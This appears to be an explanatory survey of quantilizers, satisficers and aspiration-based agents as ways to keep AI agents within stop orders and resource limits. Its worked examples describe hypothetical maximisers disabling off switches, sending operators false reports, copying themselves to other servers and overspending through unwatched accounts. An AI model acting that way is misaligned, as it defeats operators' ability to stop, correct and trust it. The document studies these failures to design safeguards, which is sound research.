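# Quantilizers, satisficing and mild optimisation as safeguards for stop orders and resource limits

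## Stop orders, resource limits and why a maximiser gets round them

Mild optimisation is an approach to AI safety in which designers build an agent that pursues a goal without trying to get the highest possible score. An agent that maximises its score often has a reason to get round anything that would halt it or limit the resources it uses. Part of the appeal of mild optimisation is that an agent that tries less hard might leave such limits alone. Researchers disagree about whether it would, and they argue mostly from simple mathematical models of agents.

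A stop constraint is an order to halt, or a cap on time, money, compute or access, that an AI should respect. A bypass is any action the AI takes to get round a stop constraint, such as disabling an off switch or spending through an account nobody watches. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may meet, including when someone tells it to stop.

Designers give an agent a score to pursue, called the proxy utility, which leaves out some of what they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this gap with a person who values L attributes, all competing for limited resources, and a score that depends on only J of them (J < L). Its example is a system that ranks posts. The designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the score includes only the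 first two. Utility is the sum of all four values, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As it moves resources towards the first two attributes, utility rises to 20 (5 on each) and then falls. When the score reaches its maximum, the values are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and utility is about 14. The paper proves that if the optimisation of such a score settles at any point, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value.

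A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected proxy utility. People's ability to stop the agent is one more thing the proxy leaves out, unless someone has written it into the score. The maximiser is an idealisation that makes the incentives easy to see, but present agents can behave very differently. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents each spent less than half of their budget for model calls, and one declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

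### Why a goal gives a reason to avoid a halt

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. The machine can't play once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. It needs no fear of death for this, because staying on is a means to playing chess. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) states the point more generally. For almost any utility function, an agent that maximises it can reach higher values by continuing to operate, and so has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

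Suppose an operator orders an agent to stop partway through a task worth 10 units. If the agent obeys, 6 units of that value are kept. If it tries to bypass the order and fails, the operator discards the work.

| Option | Result | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the order | 6 units for certain | 6 |
| Disable the off switch | 10 units with probability 0.95, otherwise 0 | 9.5 |
| Talk the operator out of the order with a false report | 10 units with probability 0.90, otherwise 0 | 9 |
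| Start a copy on another server to finish the job | 10 units with probability 0.80, otherwise 0 | 8 |

The maximiser disables the switch because 9.5 is greater than 6. It would use any bypass with a chance of success above 0.6, since 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The argument requires an agent that knows about the switch and can interfere with it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts such an agent with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and can't prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on what people want.

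In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that what is useful to have is not always rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many aims, but the time it would take and the likelihood of failure make the attempt a poor bet. Likewise, on the table's figures, a bypass with an even chance of success is worth only 5, so the maximiser obeys. Gallow also finds that rationality alone does not make a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires likely to promote its own survival, although rationality does favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and keep more choices open.

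Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, the agent in the example above would stop if it valued obeying the order at more than 3.5 units. Both objections seem right against generalisations of the argument on which every intelligent agent must resist shutdown.

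They count against the sweeping version, but much less against the case in the table, where the score covers only the task and the agent is capable enough to make a bypass easy.

### Penalties and the nearest unblocked strategy

The obvious fix is to add what the score leaves out. Suppose the designers subtract 5 units whenever the agent disables its off switch. That option now scores 4.5, which is less than obedience, so the maximiser switches to the false report, which scores 9. If the designers penalise false reports too, it starts a copy of itself on another server, which scores 8. Each penalty works on the option it covers, but the maximiser obeys only when penalties cover every route with a better than 0.6 chance of success, including routes that nobody has thought of yet.

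The online reference site Arbital calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". In its article of that name, an AI has the goal of making people happy and plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise a list of drugs, and it sets out to invent one that is not on the list. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin. If a penalty P rules out the best option X, the next best is often an X′ that resembles X in everything except what triggers P.

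Arbital expects this under three conditions. The AI must choose actions by their consequences, so that whatever made X attractive also makes its neighbours attractive. The setting must be too complex for anyone to list those neighbours, unlike noughts and crosses, where one could check every square. And the AI must lack a complete account of what people value.

A similar case occurred in the early 1980s, according to a reader's comment on Armstrong's post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame and exploited a rule that let damaged warships trade places with fuel tenders in the rear. The organisers changed the rules. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, and one new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid slowing the fleet.

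Soares and colleagues also object to penalties because an agent penalised for deception still has a reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty does not cover. They would rather not build an agent that runs such a search, even if they expected the search to fail.

A decent reply to all this is that an AI might learn the rule behind the penalties. Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, receives a ban on breaking white vases, and then breaks a blue one. Given enough such bans, it could infer that it should not break vases at all. Armstrong leaves open whether this extends to harder cases, and whether the AI would learn to manipulate the human instead. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on Arbital's page, thought the design "maximise X, but not by method Y" was so plainly hopeless that sensible people would not build it.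 Thorstad adds that language models already grasp a good deal of morality, citing GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible reasons when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is some evidence that a model can fill in an unstated rule, but weak evidence about what an agent does midway through a task when breaking the rule would raise its score.

### Caps on spending

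A maximiser has the same kind of reason to get round a spending cap. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, notes that a robot with the goal of winning at chess has a reason to acquire more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, because both would help it win.

V(b) is the score the agent expects with a budget of b, and B is the cap. Suppose a bypass secures a larger budget b′ with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing. The maximiser goes over the cap whenever p × V(b′) is greater than V(B). If extra money would still improve the result a lot, even a fairly risky bypass is worth trying. If the score has levelled off by the time spending reaches B, the agent has no reason to go over the cap. Penalties have the same problem as before. If a penalty covers overspending from the agent's own account, the closest uncovered route may be a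 second account, or another agent that pays the bill.

How well a resource limit works depends heavily on who enforces it. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting the tokens, calls and running time of AI agents, separates limits that are only stated in a prompt, which agents may ignore, from limits that outside software enforces by halting the agent. Even with enforcement, a single large call can exceed the budget, because the software can only block the calls that follow. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that termination may also destroy plans and knowledge the agent has built up, and treats a budget as something the agent itself must reason about. For a maximiser, though, an enforced limit is a stop order triggered by measured resource use, so it has a reason to get round the measurement too.

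### What a stoppable agent has to do

Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

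The fourth condition covers the copy on another server, because an agent that halts on command while its copy keeps running has not stopped in any way that matters to the operator.

Thornley's version is narrower. The agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause that press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The ban on causing the press rules out a tempting fix, which is to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose the designers of the agent in the table gave it 12 units for shutting down on command. Finishing the task is worth only 10, so the agent would gain by provoking the order, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do deliberate harm to get one. Competence is required because an inert machine would meet the other two conditions, and because developers might otherwise choose useful agents that are impossible to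 stop.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a stop, since an agent about to bring on a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. He also argues that an agent that cares about people's preferences should take a request to stop as a sign that carrying on may end badly, which lowers the value of bypassing the request. The maximiser in the table doesn't care about people's preferences, so the request doesn't change how much it values a bypass.

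Thornley proved that the difficulty extends beyond agents that maximise expected utility. Under fairly ordinary conditions, agents that prefer the button to stay unpressed will try to stop it from being pressed, and more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so. But his framework assumes that an agent never chooses an action when it prefers another available one. An agent that chooses partly at random breaks that assumption, so some forms of mild optimisation may avoid the problem.

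### Mild optimisation and low impact

Arbital's *Mild optimization* introduces the idea with a request to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints one car and stops, without filling the galaxy with pink cars or trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. A modest goal alone does not ensure this. Taylor et al. (2016) describe a system told to make only 1000 paperclips that uses every resource it has to make sure it made 1000 and that its sensors were not faulty. They want an AI that does "not try so hard".

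*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance how far a flawed score can be optimised before it stops being a reliable guide.

Low impact is easily confused with mild optimisation, but it limits an agent's side effects rather than its effort. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest describing the world by a huge number of well-chosen variables and counting an action as low-impact if it barely changes them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raises the possibility of giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact. But an agent can still be a maximiser when its goal is low impact. Taylor et al. give the example of an AI that builds a house and then keeps the owner out, because an occupied house changes the world more than an empty one. Such an agent might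 even refuse to halt if more time would let it reduce its impact further. Arbital recommends combining the two properties, since an agent that optimises mildly is less likely to exploit a hidden flaw in an impact measure. A cap on compute also differs from mild optimisation, because an agent can still maximise as hard as possible within the cap.

People disagree about how far mild optimisation would make an agent respect stop orders and resource limits. Supporters of quantilizers, which pick at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions, argue that the agent will rarely bypass these constraints if bypasses are rare among those ordinary actions. Supporters of satisficers, which accept any option that reaches a set threshold, argue that an agent that has reached its threshold has little use for more time or money. Critics answer that a satisficer could still choose a bypass.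 With a threshold of 5, every option in the table passes, so the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer obedience. Others would change the agent's preferences about being stopped rather than how hard it optimises. There are also factual disagreements about whether the quantilizer's guarantee holds for long tasks and trained models, how much the limits reduce capability, and whether today's agents get round limits because they optimise hard or for some other reason.

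## The case for quantilizers: rare actions stay rare

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in 2015 and published the design in 2016 in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. A quantilizer scores ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. Choosing among high-scoring actions steers it towards better results than people usually get, while starting from what people do steers it away from strategies they would find bizarre.

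Quantilizers are appealing for stop orders because a quantilizer's chance of bypassing one is at most a fixed multiple of a person's, however well the bypass scores.

### How a quantilizer chooses

The designers supply a proxy utility U and a base distribution D, which gives each ordinary action a its usual probability D(a). The agent then takes four steps:

1. It ranks the actions by expected proxy utility, best first.
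2. It goes down the ranking and adds up the base probabilities until they reach q.
3. It discards every action below that point.
4. It picks at random from the rest, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The surviving actions had a total probability of q and now need a total of 1, so the agent divides each one's probability by q. With Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks action a:

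- above the cutoff, Q(a) = D(a)/q
- at the cutoff, Q(a) is whatever probability is left over
- below the cutoff, Q(a) = 0

Several actions may tie at the cutoff. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, orders tied actions arbitrarily. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead splits the leftover probability among them in proportion to D. The results below are the same either way.

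This example again uses an agent that receives a stop order partway through its task. It has the same three ways to bypass the order, and now seven ways to obey it, some tidier than others. We assume that people in its position bypass the order 0.5% of the time, a rate high enough to keep the numbers readable.

| Response to the order | Score | People (q = 1) | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
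|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the off switch | 9.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Give the operator a false report | 9 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% | 30% | 0 |
| Start a copy on another server | 8 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 0 |
| Save everything, write notes, stop | 6 | 9.5% | 47.5% | 95% | 50% | 0 |
| Save everything, stop | 5.5 | 20% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save the main files, stop | 5 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
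| Save half the files, stop | 4 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save one file, stop | 3 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop without saving | 2 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the work by mistake, stop | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average score** | | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| **Chance of a bypass** | | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 50% | 100% |

At q = 0.1, the three bypasses and the tidiest way of obeying make up exactly the top 10%, so each becomes ten times as likely. At q = 0.2, the cutoff falls in the middle of "save everything, stop", so that action gets the remaining 50% rather than the 100% that dividing its base probability by q would give.

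At q = 1 the agent imitates people. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser limited to things people sometimes do. If no one ever starts a copy on another server, a quantilizer never will either, at any q.

When q is not too small, sampling is a simple way to approximate a quantilizer. For q = 0.01, the agent could draw 1,000 candidate actions from the base distribution, keep the 10 that score best, and pick one of those at random.

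### Why no action becomes much more likely

The central result is that a quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Carey's proof that Q(a) is at most D(a)/q has three cases. For actions above the cutoff, Q(a) equals D(a)/q by definition. For actions below it, Q(a) is 0. The action at the cutoff gets the probability left over from the actions above it. The cutoff is set where the base probabilities of this action and those above it add up to at least q, so dividing them by q gives a total of at least 1. The leftover probability is therefore at most D(a)/q.

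The same limit holds for any group of actions, because we can add up the inequality over the group's members. If people take some action from the group with probability r, the quantilizer does so with probability at most r/q.

The sampling version illustrates why. Suppose one ordinary action in a million is a bypass. A batch of 1,000 candidates then contains a bypass about once in a thousand batches. Even if the bypass always scores high enough to be among the 10 survivors, the agent picks one of them at random, so it chooses the bypass about once in 10,000 batches. A higher score would not raise that chance.

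### The bound on hidden costs

Taylor mainly used this result to limit the harm from whatever the proxy leaves out. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden harm of action a, meaning harm that the score doesn't count. The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/q, that sum is at most 1/q times the sum of D(a) × c(a), which is the expected hidden harm of ordinary behaviour. So a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much expected hidden harm as the people it imitates, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much.

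The case for quantilizers doesn't require anyone to know what the hidden costs are. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples. An agent that searches for the most extreme apple lacks this protection, because the rotten apple may be the most extreme one.

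Carey uses the bound to show that if people's hidden costs average at most k, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. With k = 0.1 in the example above, this guaranteed minimum is 4.2 for imitation, 5.3 at q = 0.2, 5.1 at q = 0.1 and about −2.5 at q = 0.01. Lowering q raises the minimum only while the average score rises faster than k/q. If all the actions scored about the same, imitation would be best, since departing from it would add risk for no gain.

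Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. Suppose an opponent places the hidden costs, subject only to the rule that they average k under ordinary behaviour. Against any strategy, the opponent puts all the cost on the action whose probability the strategy has multiplied the most. If the strategy has made that action t times as likely, the expected cost is t × k. So to keep the worst case to k/q, a strategy must not make any action more than 1/q times as likely. The highest-scoring strategy within that limit is a quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

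By the same reasoning, some natural alternatives to quantilizers are flawed. A strategy that ever takes an action people never take has no limit on its worst case, because the opponent can make that action as harmful as they like without changing the average harm from ordinary behaviour. Carey points out that this also affects agents that maximise a weighted sum of the score and resemblance to human behaviour. Such an agent usually settles on one action, and if the possible actions form a continuum, such as every steering angle, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so the potential harm is again unlimited.

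The guarantee depends on hidden effects being costs. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden cost of 10. These effects cancel out on average in ordinary behaviour, but if the harmful actions score better, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may choose only harmful ones. When hidden benefits can be as large as c, Carey's guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)c/q, which is 90 when c = 10 and q = 0.1. MIRI likewise warns that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

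Carey also finds cases where a quantilizer isn't the best choice. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. These results concern worst cases. In Carey's experiments, quantilizers did better than maximisers even where the theory gave no guarantee, although they often did no better than imitation.

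### What this means for stop orders

Most of these assumptions are unnecessary for stop constraints. Let r be the probability that ordinary behaviour bypasses a stop order. The quantilizer bypasses it with probability at most r/q. If r is one in a million and q is 0.01, this probability is at most one in 10,000.

The r/q limit requires no assumption about rewards. A bypass has a hidden cost of 1 and anything else has a hidden cost of 0, so there are no hidden benefits. The limit is the same whether the bypass is worth 10 units or 10 billion, even if the proxy is badly wrong or the designers forgot to mention the off switch in it.

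This is an advantage over penalties, which leave a maximiser free to use any route the designer missed. With a quantilizer, the single number r covers all routes together, including those nobody has thought of, provided that people rarely take them. A clever new way round the off switch is, if anything, less of a worry than a familiar one, because new methods are usually rare in ordinary behaviour.

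The limit also applies to delegation. An agent might obey the letter of an order while handing the job to another agent that doesn't. MIRI raises this as an objection to agents that only aim to do well enough, since building a maximiser can be a very effective way of doing well enough. It answers that a quantilizer will rarely delegate to a maximiser, because doing so is itself a bizarre action. That seems right for a single choice. Demski and Garrabrant make the narrower complaint that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. If people in the agent's position often write or modify software agents, creating a successor might not be rare, and the limit would then offer little protection against a successor that optimises harder.

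The advantage depends on an accurate estimate of r. The relevant rate is how often people bypass a stop order once they have received one, which can be much higher than the rate across all tasks. If one task in 1,000 involves a stop order and people bypass one order in 1,000, bypasses occur in only one task in a million. But when the quantilizer faces an order, r is one in 1,000, and with q = 0.01 it may bypass as many as one order in 10.

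Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, offer a way to estimate such a rate. They work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They begin with a base policy that has a good safety record, and limit how much more likely a new policy may make any action. This lets them bound the new policy's rate of safety violations without knowing how the environment works, as long as the environment stays the same. (Their bound grows with the number of steps, because every step can multiply the risk again.)

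Cloete and colleagues measure the base policy by running it N times. If no run breaks the safety rule, the true violation rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For stop orders, about 3,000 trials without a bypass are enough for 95% confidence that r is at most one in 1,000. If one trial contains a bypass, about 4,700 are needed. At q = 0.01, an r of one in 1,000 only limits the quantilizer's chance of bypassing a stop order to 10%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 at the same q would require an r of at most one in a million, and showing this would take about three million trials without a bypass, each with a stop order in it. Few organisations could watch people respond to that many stop orders, so in practice an estimate of r that low would have to rest partly on judgement.

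### When the limit offers no protection

Suppose people bypass stop orders 2% of the time, q is 1%, and every bypass scores higher than obeying. Then the best 1% of ordinary actions are all bypasses, so the quantilizer always bypasses the order. The formula doesn't help here because it gives a limit of 200%, and no probability can exceed 100%.

Even below that point, the chance of a bypass can equal the limit. If every bypass outscores every way of obeying, the quantilizer keeps all the bypasses, and its chance of a bypass is exactly r/q until it reaches 100%. In the ten-action example, which has this ranking, the chance is 2.5% at q = 0.2, 5% at q = 0.1, and 100% at q = 0.005 and below. Stop orders are likely to produce the same ranking, because an agent that keeps working usually scores higher than one that stops. The formula's worst case may therefore be the usual case after a stop order.

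So the protection is only good where r is far below q. Taylor's proposal works well for a bypass that hardly anyone would try, such as disabling monitoring software to keep a job running, but badly for common ones, such as running a few minutes over a time limit or finishing a paragraph after being told to stop. If 5% of people do one of these things and it scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 may do it every time. Whether that matters depends on the limit, but a designer who wants exact obedience won't get it by imitating people who sometimes overrun.

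A designer could also choose a better base distribution, for instance by removing every demonstration in which someone ignored an order. This lowers r, but the designer has to recognise the bypasses in the demonstrations, which brings back some of the difficulty with penalties. Any kind of bypass the designer misses can still become up to 1/q times as likely. However, it does less damage than it would under a maximiser, because it stays rare if it was rare to begin with.

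### Quantilizing when the reward signal is wrong

The score can be false as well as incomplete, for example if the agent can interfere with whatever measures its success. A spending cap has this weakness when the agent can tamper with the meter. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some situations. In one example, water from the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands there.

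The measure of success is regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the environment perfectly. Rewards run from 0 to 1 per step. If any reward might be false in any way, no agent can do well. The robot can't tell that the reward for showering is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, rather than the other way round.

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that only a limited number of states, or situations the agent can be in, have false rewards. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state, and that high rewards are common, so that, for example, at least half the states have a true reward of at least 0.5. Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have almost the greatest possible regret, because a state with a false reward may be the one that looks best. The same can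 happen to an agent that knows rewards may be false and tries to correct for it.

Their quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. Let s be the share of states with false rewards. At least a share 1 − δ of all states have a reward of δ or more, so the chance of picking a false one is at most s/(1 − δ). This is the r/q limit again, with "false state" in place of "bypass" and all states equally likely in the base distribution. The agent's average true reward is then at least

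δ × (1 − s/(1 − δ))

which is highest at δ = 1 − √s. With that threshold, average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √s)². If 0.1% of states are false, the threshold is about 0.97, the chance of picking a false state is about 3%, and regret is at most about 0.06.

They also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Each version of the grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions bring the most reward, got stuck on the false tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01 with four goal tiles. Quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 in the same setting, depending on the threshold. With only one goal tile, they averaged 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2 but 0.05 at a threshold of 0.8. Results varied a lot between runs, as expected when an agent picks once at random and keeps to that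 choice.

The assumptions are strong. Everitt and colleagues say that outside toy problems an agent usually can't stay in any state it likes. They define a more general quantilizing agent that doesn't need this ability, but they consider it too demanding to build, and its guarantee can be much weaker. The comparison with the maximisers is still informative because the agents faced the same false rewards and differed mainly in how hard they pursued them.

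A quantilizer's benefit comes from how it randomises, not from randomness alone. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent with many available actions, one of which leads to a good state and the rest to a false one. Two common methods randomise over actions, either by sometimes acting at random or by choosing better-looking actions more often. Both end up in the false state nearly all the time, because nearly every action leads there. A quantilizer that randomises over the two states reaches the good one half the time.

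The same problem could arise with stop orders. If a base distribution treated every possible computer command as equally likely, and thousands of commands kept the agent running, bypasses would be common and r would be high. A distribution drawn from human behaviour avoids this because its probabilities reflect how often people keep going after being told to stop, not how many ways there are to do so.

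### Setting q too high or too low

If q is too high, a quantilizer chooses among too many mediocre actions and achieves little more than the people it imitates, while if q is too low, the only actions left do a lot of hidden harm. In between there may be a range where most of the remaining actions score well and do little harm. In the ten-action example, q = 0.1 is in that range if a 5% chance of a bypass is tolerable, and q = 0.001 is far below it.

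There may also be no such range. If the only way to score highly is to do something harmful, every setting of q gives either poor results or harmful ones. The problem is then in the score, and a quantilizer can't fix it. With stop constraints, this happens when a task is impossible within its limits, such as a job that needs twice the compute the cap allows. Every plan that finishes the job breaks the cap, so the best an obedient agent can do is leave the job unfinished.

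One variation is to choose among actions that score within, say, 10% of the best available, however common or rare they are. This includes fewer mediocre actions, but makes it more likely that all the qualifying actions are harmful. In the example, the best score is 9.5, so an action must score at least 8.55 to qualify, and the only two that do are bypasses. The r/q limit also no longer holds, because the qualifying actions may be a tiny fraction of ordinary behaviour.

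Demski and Garrabrant worry about how developers would set q in practice. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk builds, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the example, the average score climbs from 4.3 to 5.8, 6.1, 7.5 and 9.5 as q falls. A developer who watches only the score sees steady progress, and the largest gains come when the agent starts to bypass its orders regularly.

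The r/q limit suggests that it is safer to choose q before looking at the scores. If the designers will accept a bypass chance of at most t, q must be at least r/t. With r at one in a million and t at one in 10,000, q can be as low as 0.01. With r at one in 1,000, the same t would require a q of 10, but q can't exceed 1. In that case even perfect imitation bypasses orders too often, and the designers need a better base distribution.

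Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trustworthy base distribution would come from, and Taylor's theorems do not resolve that question. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That fairly describes the original proposal, but the limit is simple enough to apply to any system whose designers can say how often its starting behaviour goes wrong and how far they have moved it from that behaviour.

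## The case for agents that aim for enough

A quantilizer still has to rank actions by score, whereas a satisficer only needs an option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in 1956, joining "satisfy" and "suffice", to describe how people and animals choose when they can't work out the best option. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, give the example of someone looking for a flat who stops searching after finding one that is good enough. The hope for AI is that an agent that has enough has no reason to bypass a stop order.

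Whether that is true depends on how designers turn "enough" into a rule, and at least four different designs share the name.

### Four ways to make nine paperclips

Suppose an agent must make nine good paperclips. It has enough wire for twelve, and one paperclip in 100 has a fault that the agent can't detect. If it makes nine, an average of 8.91 will be good, and the chance that all nine are good is 91%.

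A first-fit satisficer follows Simon's rule of considering plans one at a time and carrying out the first that passes a threshold, say an 85% chance of nine good paperclips. Once it has made nine, stopping passes the threshold, but so does making three more or buying a paperclip factory. The agent's safety therefore depends on the order in which it considers these plans.

A random satisficer picks at random from all the plans that pass. After the agent has made nine paperclips, stopping may be one of thousands of passing plans, so it will probably do something else. Unlike a quantilizer, it has no base distribution to make strange plans unlikely.

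A capped maximiser gets one point for each good paperclip up to nine, and nothing for any after that. It might seem that this agent would stop at nine, but it can't be sure that all nine are good, and spares raise its expected score:

| Paperclips made | Expected points |
|---|---|
| 9 | 8.91 |
| 10 | 8.996 |
| 11 | 8.9998 |

Each spare adds less certainty than the one before, but always adds some. If nothing else lowers the agent's score, it uses up its wire and then looks for other ways to be more certain, like the 1000-paperclip system that Taylor et al. describe.

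An aspiration agent tries to make the expected number of good paperclips exactly nine. Nine finished paperclips leave it 0.09 short, and a tenth would add 0.99 on average, so it makes a tenth with a probability of 1 in 11 and then stops. If its aspiration is a range, such as 8.9 to 9.1, it can stop at nine. The agent gains nothing from extra certainty, and making a batch of spares would push the expected number above its target.

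This upper limit is the main difference between an aspiration and a threshold. An agent with a threshold of at least nine paperclips can still make as many as possible.

### The aspiration-based programme

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads SatisfIA, a project on aspiration agents. *Aspiration-based designs 1: informal introduction* (2024) argues that people have never agreed on a complete account of what is valuable. Even if they did, it might be impossible to write it in a form a machine could compute, or to check that the machine was following it. The project therefore aims for AI that doesn't maximise any function of the state of the world. In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig defines optimising as searching for the maximum or minimum of a function, so merely improving something doesn't count.

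The team also assumes that engineers must write the agent's decision procedure by hand rather than let it emerge from training. This rules out an agent made of a single large neural network, so the proposal wouldn't make today's language models safer as they stand. In the introduction, the team calls the work exploratory and says it has no clear conclusions yet.

An agent can meet a target on average and still cause a disaster. *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of an agent asked to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could randomly cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average. The paper's algorithm is designed to reach the average through moderate actions instead.

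The post's example is a robot butler that aims to get 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six.

1. The agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals for each action. These are 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for the bus, and 0 for staying at home.
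2. It adjusts its aspiration to fit each action. It would aim for 3 apples if it walked, 2.5 if it took the bus and 0 if it stayed.
3. It picks one action that aims at or above 2.5 and one that aims at or below it, then randomises between them so that the average is 2.5. If it picks walking and staying, it walks with probability 5/6. If it picks the bus and staying, it always takes the bus.
4. It passes the aspiration on to the next step. For the bus, 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so on reaching the market the agent aims a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If the bus is late, it aims for 0. The average is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

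The post proves that this procedure meets any feasible aspiration on average, provided that the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly.

### Several targets at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures at once. The aspiration becomes a region in a space with one dimension per measure. In one example, an agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the measures into a single score, so it can't make up for overspending by doing well on another measure unless the designers built that trade-off into the region.

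The agent first works out which combinations of expected totals are feasible, again working backwards from the end, where nothing more can be gained or lost. If two policies give different combinations, the agent can reach any weighted average of them by randomising between the policies, so the feasible set is convex.

This set can have a huge number of corners, so Dima and colleagues replace it with a simplex, which is a line segment for one measure, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. With d measures, the simplex has d + 1 corners, each the expected result of one reference policy. Every point in the simplex is feasible because the agent can mix these policies. The algorithm finds suitable reference policies by adding ones in directions it has not yet covered until the corners surround a point in the aspiration. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long this takes, but in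 their experiments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to d.

At each step, the agent freely picks one candidate from all available actions, and one more in the direction of each corner. For each candidate, it shifts its aspiration into the region that is feasible after that action, shrinking it if necessary to fit. It then gives the free candidate as much probability as it can while using the others to keep the average inside the original aspiration. After acting, the agent shifts and shrinks the aspiration again to fit the resulting situation. Because of this shrinking, an agent that starts with the goal "at least nine" can also end up with an upper limit.

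Designers can add safety criteria to the choice of the free candidate. Far more policies usually fulfil an aspiration than maximise a score, which leaves the agent room to choose the safer ones. Dima and colleagues suggest giving each action a loss g for being unsafe and picking actions with probability proportional to exp(−βg), where a larger β favours safer actions more strongly. They advise against always choosing the action with the lowest loss, because that would again mean optimising hard for a measure that may be flawed.

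### A stop order before and after the target

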